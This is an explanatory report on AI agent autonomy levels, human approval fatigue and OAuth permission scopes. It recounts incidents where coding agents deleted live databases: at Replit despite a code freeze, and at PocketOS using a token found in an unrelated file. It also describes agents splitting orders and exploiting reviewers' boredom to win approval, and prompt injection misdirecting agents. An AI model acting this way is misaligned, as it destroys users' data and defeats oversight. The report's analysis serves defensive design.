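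Their evidence for this is limited. They want different reviewers to give similar systems the same grade, but they have not reported testing whether reviewers do, and they leave the study of how judgements vary to future work. Disagreement seems likely at A3, where a reviewer must decide whether an action is reversible. One reviewer might call an order reversible because the supplier accepts returns, while another might call it irreversible because the company pays the return postage.

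Engin and Hand accept much of this reply. They call categories essential for making decisions and warn that rules which change too often create uncertainty. They propose measuring the underlying properties, then drawing the lines between categories where the evidence suggests and moving them when necessary. They compare this to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and divide into categories at 25 and 30. The comparison also shows the appeal of a single number, since the index reduces two measurements to one.

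A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet measure authority or accountability as reliably as height and weight. Engin and Hand suggest combining components such as who has final approval and who can override a decision, but they acknowledge that validated measures have yet to be developed. Until then, a company that replaced its five levels with scores on three dimensions might add detail without improving accuracy.

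A few autonomy levels are worth keeping, provided that each scale measures only one thing. Human involvement is a good thing to measure because a reviewer can check which actions the agent will not take without a person. Spending limits and reversibility are better recorded separately, because a company could raise an agent's spending limit from $500 to $50,000 without changing its autonomy level.

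The sample disclosure record for the purchasing agent has no autonomy level. Under "human involvement", it shows that an employee approves each order, which a supplier can understand without knowing any of the scales. If Harbour Foods also wants a grade so that software can sort large numbers of agents, the record should include the scale's name next to the number.

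## How is an autonomy level assigned, and does it hold in use?

Someone has to decide whether Harbour Foods' purchasing agent may pay suppliers without asking. Companies that have published their methods for this decision mostly consider what could go wrong and how easily staff could fix it. The autonomy level they assign sets out how people should supervise the agent. Studies of programmers, the heaviest users of agents so far, suggest that their actual supervision is often much weaker.

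### ExxonMobil's procedure

ExxonMobil's reviewers start with a system's capability rating, which sets the ceiling on its permitted autonomy. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible damage, the safeguards, who is accountable, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1, the lowest. In the rare case where even A1 is too risky, Zheng and colleagues say the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

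Under this procedure, a better model can raise the maximum autonomy level but doesn't by itself give an agent more freedom. Accountability can also limit the level, because a company should not allow more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. At A3, a failure is an unwanted action that a supervisor may catch. At A4, nobody supervises the individual steps, and failures come mostly from the goals and limits that people set beforehand. If nobody at Harbour Foods would take responsibility for a badly written spending rule, the purchasing agent is not ready for A4, even if it performs well.

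The procedure does not define acceptable risk. ExxonMobil relies on the questionnaires and trained advisers of a review process it had already run for two years to decide what is acceptable. Another company could copy the flowchart and still have no way to answer its main question, which is whether the risk is acceptable.

When an engineer asks the company's data-repair system to "find and fix data gaps", one sub-agent finds the gaps, another reads logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each sub-agent rates only C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the sub-agents turn a goal into a plan and carry it out. Rating only the sub-agents would underestimate what the system can do.

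The ceiling was therefore A4, but the reviewers chose A3 because of the damage an unsupervised repair could do. They considered A3 safe enough because staff can check the repaired data against an independent source and reverse a bad repair. These reasons depend on each other, since being able to reverse a repair is of little use if nobody notices the error.

The oil-field system, which may only advise, meets neither criterion because its advice can lead to irreversible actions and nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source. The reviewers may later allow it more autonomy for particular tasks whose results staff can verify.

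### Levels for tasks and levels for reviews

ExxonMobil assigns one level to a whole system, but Dayos, an automation company whose case appears in IMDA's framework, assigns different levels to the same agent's tasks. The agent handles all of Dayos's internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

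| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the person who made the request confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

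This approach suits an agent with a varied job. With one level for the whole agent, Dayos would have had to either make engineers approve every password reset or let the agent change security settings.

The boundaries between tiers need care, however. "Access requests" are in the automated tier and "permission modifications" are in the closed one, but granting someone access often means changing their permissions. The agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity, so a mistake could put a dangerous request in the automated tier. Reversibility can also mislead. Dayos can reverse a password reset, but if the request came from an impostor, they may already have read information in the account.

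A reviewer audits a sample of the automated cases every two weeks. IMDA reports that Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but does not say how many requests the agent got wrong.

MSD, the drug company known in North America as Merck, assigns agents to five levels of agency based on factors such as their permissions, the data they can reach and the human oversight they receive. The level determines how thoroughly MSD reviews an agent before deployment. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through the company's standard AI impact assessment, and higher ones go to its enterprise architecture team, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that checks an agent's actions against company policy as the agent works. It will not enable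 those levels until the software is in place.

This saves effort in a company with 75,000 employees, but it makes the initial classification very important. A team that underrates its own agent would send it through the lightest review, which is the least likely to catch the error.

### Autonomy certificates

All these companies grade agents for their own use, so an outsider has to take their word for the result. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given a particular environment and a particular set of models, prompts and tools. The process would work as follows:

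1. The developer gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent for private testing. It also submits an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own tests.
3. If the results support the case, the body issues the certificate. If not, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.
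4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.
5. If the agent's components or its environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate by the same process, though a minor change may need only a quick review.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning for an L5 agent, and on whether an L3 agent consults its user at the right moments. Certificates could also help engineers combine agents. In a team of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

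Renewal looks like the scheme's weak point. The purchasing agent's certificate would have lapsed when the vendor moved from model version 4.1 to 4.2. It would lapse again if Harbour Foods gave the agent a tool for editing the stock database. The vendor would hold the certificate but might never hear about the new tool. The scheme would work best for a product whose developer also controls where and how it runs.

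### Measuring the help an agent needs

A certifying body could check a claimed autonomy level with Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, which measures how much help an agent needs to reach a success threshold. The helper, which can be a person or another AI system, keeps a log that evaluators use to assign the level.

The test could take many attempts. If an agent can pass only with L1 help, evaluators who start with no help need five rounds, or 500 attempts on a set of 100 tasks. They can reduce this number by starting at the level they expect. If the agent passes with L3 help and then fails with only L4 help, they can stop after 200 attempts and rate it L3.

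A more basic problem is that the help an agent needs can differ from the help it is designed to request. Feng and colleagues say an evaluation should measure the help an agent requests, but their procedure finds the least help it needs to succeed.

Suppose an agent must get 90 out of 100 orders right to pass (T = 90), and a vendor builds two purchasing agents on the same model. Without help, each gets 80 right. The first agent asks the employee about 15 of the 20 orders it would otherwise get wrong. It gets 85 right with simple approvals and 95 right with full answers to its questions, so it rates L3. The second agent never asks. If the employee helps only on request, the agent gets 80 right in every round, so it never passes and gets no level. Yet the second agent is more autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, because its developers designed it to work without its user.

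The result could also mislead a buyer. If the employee volunteered advice during the test, the bold agent might get 95 orders right with L3 help and receive an L3 certificate. The buyer would expect an agent that consults its user, but it would place 20 wrong orders in every 100 without asking anyone.

Evaluators could avoid this by counting the agent's requests for help separately from its success rate. In the example, the cautious agent makes 15 useful requests per 100 orders and the bold one makes none. The success rate would still be worth reporting because it measures how much the employee's help improves the result.

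### What users do with the approve button

Once an agent is in use, its users can change how closely they supervise it. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

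Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when necessary rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but their higher rate of interruption is only modest evidence of vigilance. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

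Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people seem to supervise complex work less closely, even though it is harder to check.

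Independent data support part of this account. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of prompts. They were clearly paying attention, but most of their objections came after the agent had finished a turn. A user can still have code rewritten at that point, but can no longer stop a payment.

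Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in this dataset. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups of users differ, and early adopters who publish their logs may not be typical. Still, the disagreement matters for L3 and L4 because both levels depend on the agent asking when it needs to.

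### Approval without attention

More recent figures cast doubt on step-by-step approval itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and that about a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

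The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering result about human reviewers, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. But the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from fatigue, and other evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but says nothing about what the script will do. (Some reports involved both problems.)

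Even people who take their time can miss errors and feel sure that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the visible checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

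A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Such a drop would still be a serious problem for an agent that is usually right, because its reviewers would rarely see the kind of failure that made these participants more careful.

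This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, particularly one that has worked well before. More experience with agents does not seem to correct it. In the same study, better Python programmers caught more hidden defects, but people who regularly used agents did no better than those who didn't.

### Is an approver still overseeing the agent?

Feng and colleagues anticipated this problem at L4, where the user is an approver, and listed "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions. They also asked whether an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's boredom to gradually get approval for riskier actions.

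An employee with a 97% approval rate may be reviewing orders carefully or rubber-stamping them. Suppose the purchasing agent submits 1,000 orders, of which 30 are wrong. An employee who reads every order and rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. An employee who rejects 30 orders at random has the same rate, but would stop only about one of the wrong orders on average.

The useful figure is the share of wrong orders that the employee catches. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, the employee would stop about four of the 30 wrong orders and approve the other 26. The label "approver" would still correctly identify who has the power to refuse an order, which matters when the company works out who was responsible, but it would not show that anyone had checked the order.

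Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a request when it concerns a decision they understand and care about. An employee may therefore do more good by reviewing the purchasing agent's choice of suppliers once a month than by approving every box of paper it orders.

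Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its advice fits evidence from outside the company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents more through a changing set of practices than through a single act of approval. These practices begin while developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continue as they verify the results.

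### Making approval count

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. IMDA recommends keeping human approval for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual for the agent, and letting users add checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. Users seem to want this too. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, while another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

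The Chinese technology company Tencent follows a similar policy in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. Reading a file needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks for approval again, even if the user has already approved that type. Without this check, one hasty approval could cover months of work.

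Users can also write their own rules for when an agent must ask permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that people without software backgrounds write in plain language about everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting files. Such rules would mean fewer prompts, but the paper notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

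Approval requests could be clearer. IMDA suggests keeping them short and stating the risk, and CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user can recover from the action. For example, an employee would see "this order cannot be cancelled" next to the button. But if the model that proposes an action also explains it, a hijacked agent could make a harmful action sound safe. A warning directly from the payment system would be harder to fake.

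Some dangers can't be seen in any single request. If an employee would refuse to approve a $900 chair, the purchasing agent could order the frame and the seat separately for $450 each, and each order would look reasonable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

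Companies can also check how carefully people review an agent's actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change actions and how long they take to decide. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring a written reason for each approval or rejection. Decision time looks like the more useful measure, since a low rejection rate may mean that the agent is good. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. The amount of typing and clicking was a poor guide to whether they caught it. People who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. But reviewers who know the company is timing them may just wait before clicking.

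A more direct test would copy Anthropic's experiment. Harbour Foods could occasionally slip a wrong order into the employee's queue, block it from reaching the supplier, and record whether the employee rejected it. This would measure the catch rate, and each missed order would also be a visible failure of the kind that makes people more careful for a while.

The most ambitious remedy automates routine approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may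 have differed in other ways.

Willison (2026), in the programmer's blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any automated check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like an ordinary part of the job. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

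Auto mode puts an agent under an automated check, which moves it closer to "agent operates, human observes" on IMDA's scale. IMDA considers failure more likely with greater autonomy, but Anthropic's results suggest that an agent can move up the scale and cause less harm if people had been approving most of its requests reflexively. The result would be different for a reviewer who sees five important requests a week and reads them all.

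At Harbour Foods, the entry "an employee approves each order" in the agent's disclosure record could remain accurate long after the employee stopped reading the orders. A manager would learn much more from an entry such as "in October, the employee rejected seven of ten planted errors".

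## What does a static authorisation scope grant, and what does it leave out?

An employee who approves orders without reading them protects the company very little, but an authorisation scope can limit the purchasing agent even when nobody is paying attention. When the agent sends a request, the supplier's service checks its permissions and refuses anything outside them, whatever the model has output. A static scope, set before the task begins, typically permits one type of action at one service, such as placing orders with a particular supplier. It typically doesn't limit how much the agent may spend or why, and it stays the same if the order stops making sense.

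### How OAuth works

Many online services manage scopes with OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. Most people have seen it as the screen where they choose whether to let one app read their contacts in another. The alternative is to give the program a password, which lets it do everything the account can do.

For the purchasing agent, OAuth involves four parties. The employee has an account with an office supplier, and the agent's software wants to use it. The supplier's ordering service accepts the orders. An authorisation server, which the supplier may run itself, issues the access tokens. The process goes as follows:

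1. The agent's software opens a page from the authorisation server in the employee's browser. The request names the agent, the ordering service and the scope it wants, "orders:write".
2. The employee logs in on that page, reads what the agent is asking for, and consents. The agent never sees the password.
3. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
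4. The agent's software attaches the token to every request it sends to the ordering service.
5. The service checks that an authorisation server it trusts issued the token for this service, that the token has not expired, and that its scope covers the request. If so, the service accepts the order.
6. When the token expires, perhaps after an hour, the service rejects it. The software then needs a new one. It can ask the employee again or use a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that some authorisation servers issue for this purpose.

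The employee decides only at the second step. The agent might then place a dozen orders, and the supplier would check the token each time without consulting the employee.

### Reading a token

Some tokens are meaningless strings that a service has to look up, but many are short pieces of structured text with a digital signature. This invented example leaves out the signature and gives the expiry time in readable form.

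```
{
  "iss": "supplier-login",
  "sub": "employee-2207",
  "client_id": "PA-0417-2291",
  "aud": "supplier-orders",
  "scope": "orders:write",
  "exp": "3 November 2026, 15:00"
}
```

The supplier can tell from the token that its own login service issued it ("iss") for use with its ordering service ("aud"). It can also tell that the token went to agent PA-0417-2291, acting for employee 2207, and permits orders until three o'clock.

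The supplier can't tell whether the employee wanted this particular order, or even whether the agent sent it. The usual kind of access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, as a cinema ticket does. The "client_id" line shows which program received the token, but a thief who copied the token would present the same line.

The supplier also decides what "orders:write" means. If the scope covers single orders now and the supplier extends it to monthly subscriptions next year, every agent that already has it will gain the new power without anyone's consent. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists such silent changes among common mistakes in scope design.

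### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

An agent may need a tool its developer didn't know about, so it can't always start with the right token. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, the agent's software can first send a request without a token. The tool's server rejects this with an error that gives the location of the authorisation server and, ideally, the scopes the request needs. The software then gets a token through OAuth and tries again.

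Each token should work with only one server. The agent's software must name the server when it asks for a token, and the server must reject any token meant for another. If the purchasing agent used the same token for the supplier's ordering tool and a stranger's currency converter, the stranger could copy the token and place orders.

If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, such as returning a faulty printer, the server should refuse and list the missing scope. The software can then ask the employee to consent to a new token. Under the rules, the software should request the old scopes along with the new one, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. Tokens therefore tend to accumulate scopes. An agent that needed to return one printer in the morning may still be able to return things in the afternoon, because the procedure has no step for giving up a permission.

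Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in the July version and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. One requires the agent's software to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response includes that information. The check matters more for an agent that deals with many authorisation servers than for an app that deals with one.

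Tabata also points out that ordinary OAuth systems often assume short interactions, whereas an agent may keep working long after its user has left. The July version explains how software can request refresh tokens for such work. A refresh token would let the purchasing agent run all week, but it would also extend the consent the employee gave on Monday to orders nobody had in mind at the time.

The Model Context Protocol does not require a server to use authorisation. When a tool communicates with the agent directly on the same computer, the protocol recommends that the software take credentials from that computer's environment instead. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, emphasises that an agent using OAuth never holds the user's password or a long-lived key. That advantage disappears if the agent can find such a key in a file.

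### The case for static scopes

The main advantage of a scope is that the service enforces it outside the model. If the purchasing agent has only "catalogue:read", it can't place an order, even if the model misreads its instructions or someone tricks it.

A static scope is also predictable. The same request always gets the same answer, so Harbour Foods can test the limit once before deployment and expect it to hold. It is also easier to inspect than most other controls on agents, because an auditor can list every token the company's agents hold and see what each one permits without understanding how the model works.

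Narrow scopes also limit the harm from mistakes. If someone steals a token that permits only stationery orders, the company can revoke it without stopping the agent's other work. MCP's security guidance warns that revoking a token with every privilege disrupts everything that depends on it. That gives a company a reason to hesitate when it should act quickly. The guidance also notes that people turn down consent screens that list too many permissions.

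### What "orders:write" leaves out

The sample token doesn't include the employee's $500 limit, so the scope would allow the agent to order $5,000 worth of chairs. The supplier could create a scope called "orders:write:500", but it would have to program its ordering service to apply the limit, and a hundred orders of $499 would still pass unless the service also kept a running total. Harbour Foods could cap the agent's payment card instead, but this wouldn't help if the supplier invoices at the end of the month.

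A static scope also leaves out purpose. The token would be the same whether the agent was replacing an empty toner cartridge or buying a tenth spare. A log of the agent's intent, which Booth and colleagues ask about, would help an investigator afterwards. But the agent would supply that intent, and if it had misunderstood its task, it would record the wrong purpose.

A scope also doesn't restrict the order of an agent's actions. Harbour Foods may want its agent to collect three quotes, get approval and then order. With "quotes:read" and "orders:write", the agent can order before getting approval, or without collecting any quotes. The supplier checks each request separately, so it can't distinguish a premature order from a proper one.

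An agent can also combine data it is allowed to read and infer something that no single source reveals. Suppose it may read next year's staffing totals to estimate how much paper to buy, and the seating plan to arrange deliveries. Together they might reveal which team is about to lose its jobs. Each system correctly grants access to its own data, but neither can detect what the agent infers from both.

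Circumstances can also change after someone grants the permission. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not change its access to the database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

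Short expiry times limit this last problem, which IMDA has also pointed out, but don't remove it, because an agent can do damage within an hour.

Some of these gaps are easier to close because a supplier can add up an agent's orders or refuse one that has no quote attached. Under MCP's guidance, servers should not treat the scopes in a token as a sufficient check. Purpose and combined data are harder to check because the supplier lacks the information to judge them.

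### Too much access, or a stalled agent

Least privilege is easy to apply when someone can list in advance what a job requires. An agent that reorders toner, for example, might need to read the stock level, read the catalogue and place an order. But if the supplier discontinues the cartridge, the agent also needs to find out which printers the company owns, ask the supplier about a substitute, and perhaps return a box that doesn't fit. With only the first three permissions, it stops halfway. An administrator who tries to foresee everything will also let it read the equipment register, send messages and request refunds, most of which it will never need to do.

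Under MCP's rules, this uncertainty leads to broad grants. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software is supposed to request every scope on the server's published list. The reason given in the guidance is that general-purpose software doesn't know enough about each service to choose, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. The published list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. But the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and when a server does this, the software requests them all. The consent screen is then the only safeguard, and people who approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to use it to limit the grant.

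When an agent needs more access, a server can also choose whether to request only what the current operation needs, add related scopes that are often used together, or include whatever it expects the agent to need soon. The guidance recommends the second option. It also warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, though in practice this may be hard to tell apart from anticipating the agent's needs.

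Requesting a narrow scope can leave work unfinished when nobody is available to approve more access. If the purchasing agent runs at night and the supplier refuses a request, the software can't get the employee's consent until morning. MCP advises software to retry only a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent. An agent that acts on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may give up immediately. Giving up is safe, but a manager who repeatedly finds the same job unfinished will be tempted to grant the agent every permission.

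Broad access can go unnoticed until an agent uses it. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services had a brief interruption, which the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an engineer takes on for a job) and argued any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes a spokesperson as saying the role had "broader permissions than expected" and that this was not "an AI autonomy issue".

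Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious interest in that distinction. It is right that the role made the damage possible, but excess permissions are more dangerous when held by an agent that chooses its own steps than by an engineer who uses only a few of them. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which addressed both risks.

### Valid permissions and misleading text

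A scope limits what an agent can do but not who influences it. The model receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's catalogue as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. If a prompt injection in the catalogue leads it to order expensive chairs, the harness attaches the token as usual, and the supplier accepts the order.

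The agent in this example is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. OAuth keeps out people who don't have a token, but the attacker doesn't need to steal or forge one, because the agent presents its own.

The scope still limits how bad the result can be. An agent with only "catalogue:read" can't place an order, even when following the hidden instruction. But the instruction might lead the agent to put false prices in its report, and the employee might then order the chairs.

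For more complicated systems, IMDA suggests "taint tracing", which means mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. At Harbour Foods, the map would show that text written by suppliers reaches a model that can spend money. The company could then split the job between two agents. The first would read the catalogues but have no power to order. It would pass only item numbers and prices, in a fixed format, to the second, which would place the orders. A supplier could still lie about a price, but it would have much less opportunity to give the second agent instructions.

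### The deletion at PocketOS

An agent can also misuse permissions without an attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, is the founder's account of what followed.

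The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single command without asking anyone. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live customer database on that volume, along with the database's backups.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

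The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its past actions is not a reliable record of why it acted. But with a suitably limited token, the wrong guess would have produced only an error message.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single workspace or project did exist, and that Crane's had the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

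Both were partly right. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a column about software blunders, explains that even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within its environment. Customers could limit where a token worked but not which actions it allowed. Whether a narrower scope would have saved the database depends on which of the two it limited.

| Token in the file | Could it manage the live domains? | Could it delete the live database? |
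|---|---|---|
| Whole account (the one the agent found) | Yes | Yes |
| Live environment only | Yes | Yes |
| Staging environment only | No | Probably not |
| Domain changes only (not available) | Yes | No |

The narrowest token that could do Crane's job would therefore not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS needed a scope that Railway didn't offer.

PocketOS had also never assigned this token to the agent. It had given the agent access to files, and one of them contained the token, which was a bearer token and so worked for anyone who read it. A company can limit the credentials it issues to an agent and still leave others within the agent's reach, and the agent's action-space includes whatever those allow. Searching the agent's files for forgotten tokens would have been as useful here as a better scope.

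Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume when the command comes from software, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent can still call a permitted tool at the wrong moment, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

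Replit's fix limits what its agent can do. Replit's *Production databases* explains that the agent now works on a development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy. The agent can't delete live records through that access, even if it guesses wrong or misreads something. A token limited to managing domains would have protected PocketOS's database in the same way, but the agent could still have used it to remove the web addresses that customers relied on.

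## Can permissions change with the task and still set limits?

A token with the scope "orders:write" lets the purchasing agent place an order of any size, even though the employee wanted to spend at most $500. Engineers have developed several ways to make permissions more precise or let them change during a job. Making permissions more precise is mostly beneficial, but letting them change automatically is riskier, because anyone who can fool the software that adjusts a permission may be able to widen it.

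### Stating the amount and the payee

OAuth has an extension for detailed permissions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that ordinary scopes suit broad requests, such as reading someone's profile, but cannot express a request to pay 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension lets a program send a structured description instead. For the office supplies, it might look like this (the names are invented):

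```
{
  "type": "supplier_order",
  "actions": ["place"],
  "payee": "Northside Office Supplies",
  "maximum": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" }
}
```

The authorisation server asks the employee to consent to these details, and the supplier's ordering service can then refuse an order for $520. The server must also reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. A server that skipped unfamiliar fields might drop the maximum and issue a token with no limit.

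Each supplier has to define its own type of description and program its service to enforce it. The standard fields can also grant more than a company intends. If Harbour Foods sends one description that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "orders" and "invoices", the agent may be able to change invoices as well as orders. To let the agent place orders but only read invoices, the company has to send two descriptions.

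A maximum per order still doesn't limit the number of orders.

### Asking for more partway through

Suppose an agent is authorised to spend $500, but the basket comes to $520. The agent needs a way to request the extra $20 without receiving much broader access. Under the Model Context Protocol, a service can already refuse a request and name the missing scope, but a scope's name usually can't express an amount.

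*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a similar refusal for structured permissions. In the February version, the service may return a complete description of the permission it requires, which the agent's software can pass straight to the authorisation server. The employee would then see a request for one order of $520 from one supplier. A revised draft followed in June, but the proposal is not yet a standard.

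Step-up approval (requesting extra authority during a task) suits rare exceptions. It protects the company only if the employee reads each request, and people who approve nearly every prompt tend not to. The draft is convenient because the supplier's service writes the description, but this also lets a dishonest supplier refuse a $480 order and return a request for $4,800. Harbour Foods' own software should compare the request with the basket before showing it to anyone, and send any order above $1,000 to somebody with more authority than the employee.

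### Checking each action against current facts

Another approach keeps the token unchanged and applies rules every time the agent acts. Security engineers call this attribute-based access control because the rules use attributes, which are facts about the agent, the data and the circumstances. Harbour Foods might allow an order only if the agent belongs to procurement, the supplier is on the approved list, the total is at most $500, and the stockroom system shows the item is running low.

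With such rules, the company can respond to events without reissuing tokens. If one of its three approved suppliers reports a break-in, an administrator can mark that supplier as suspended, and the payment system will refuse the agent's next order from it.

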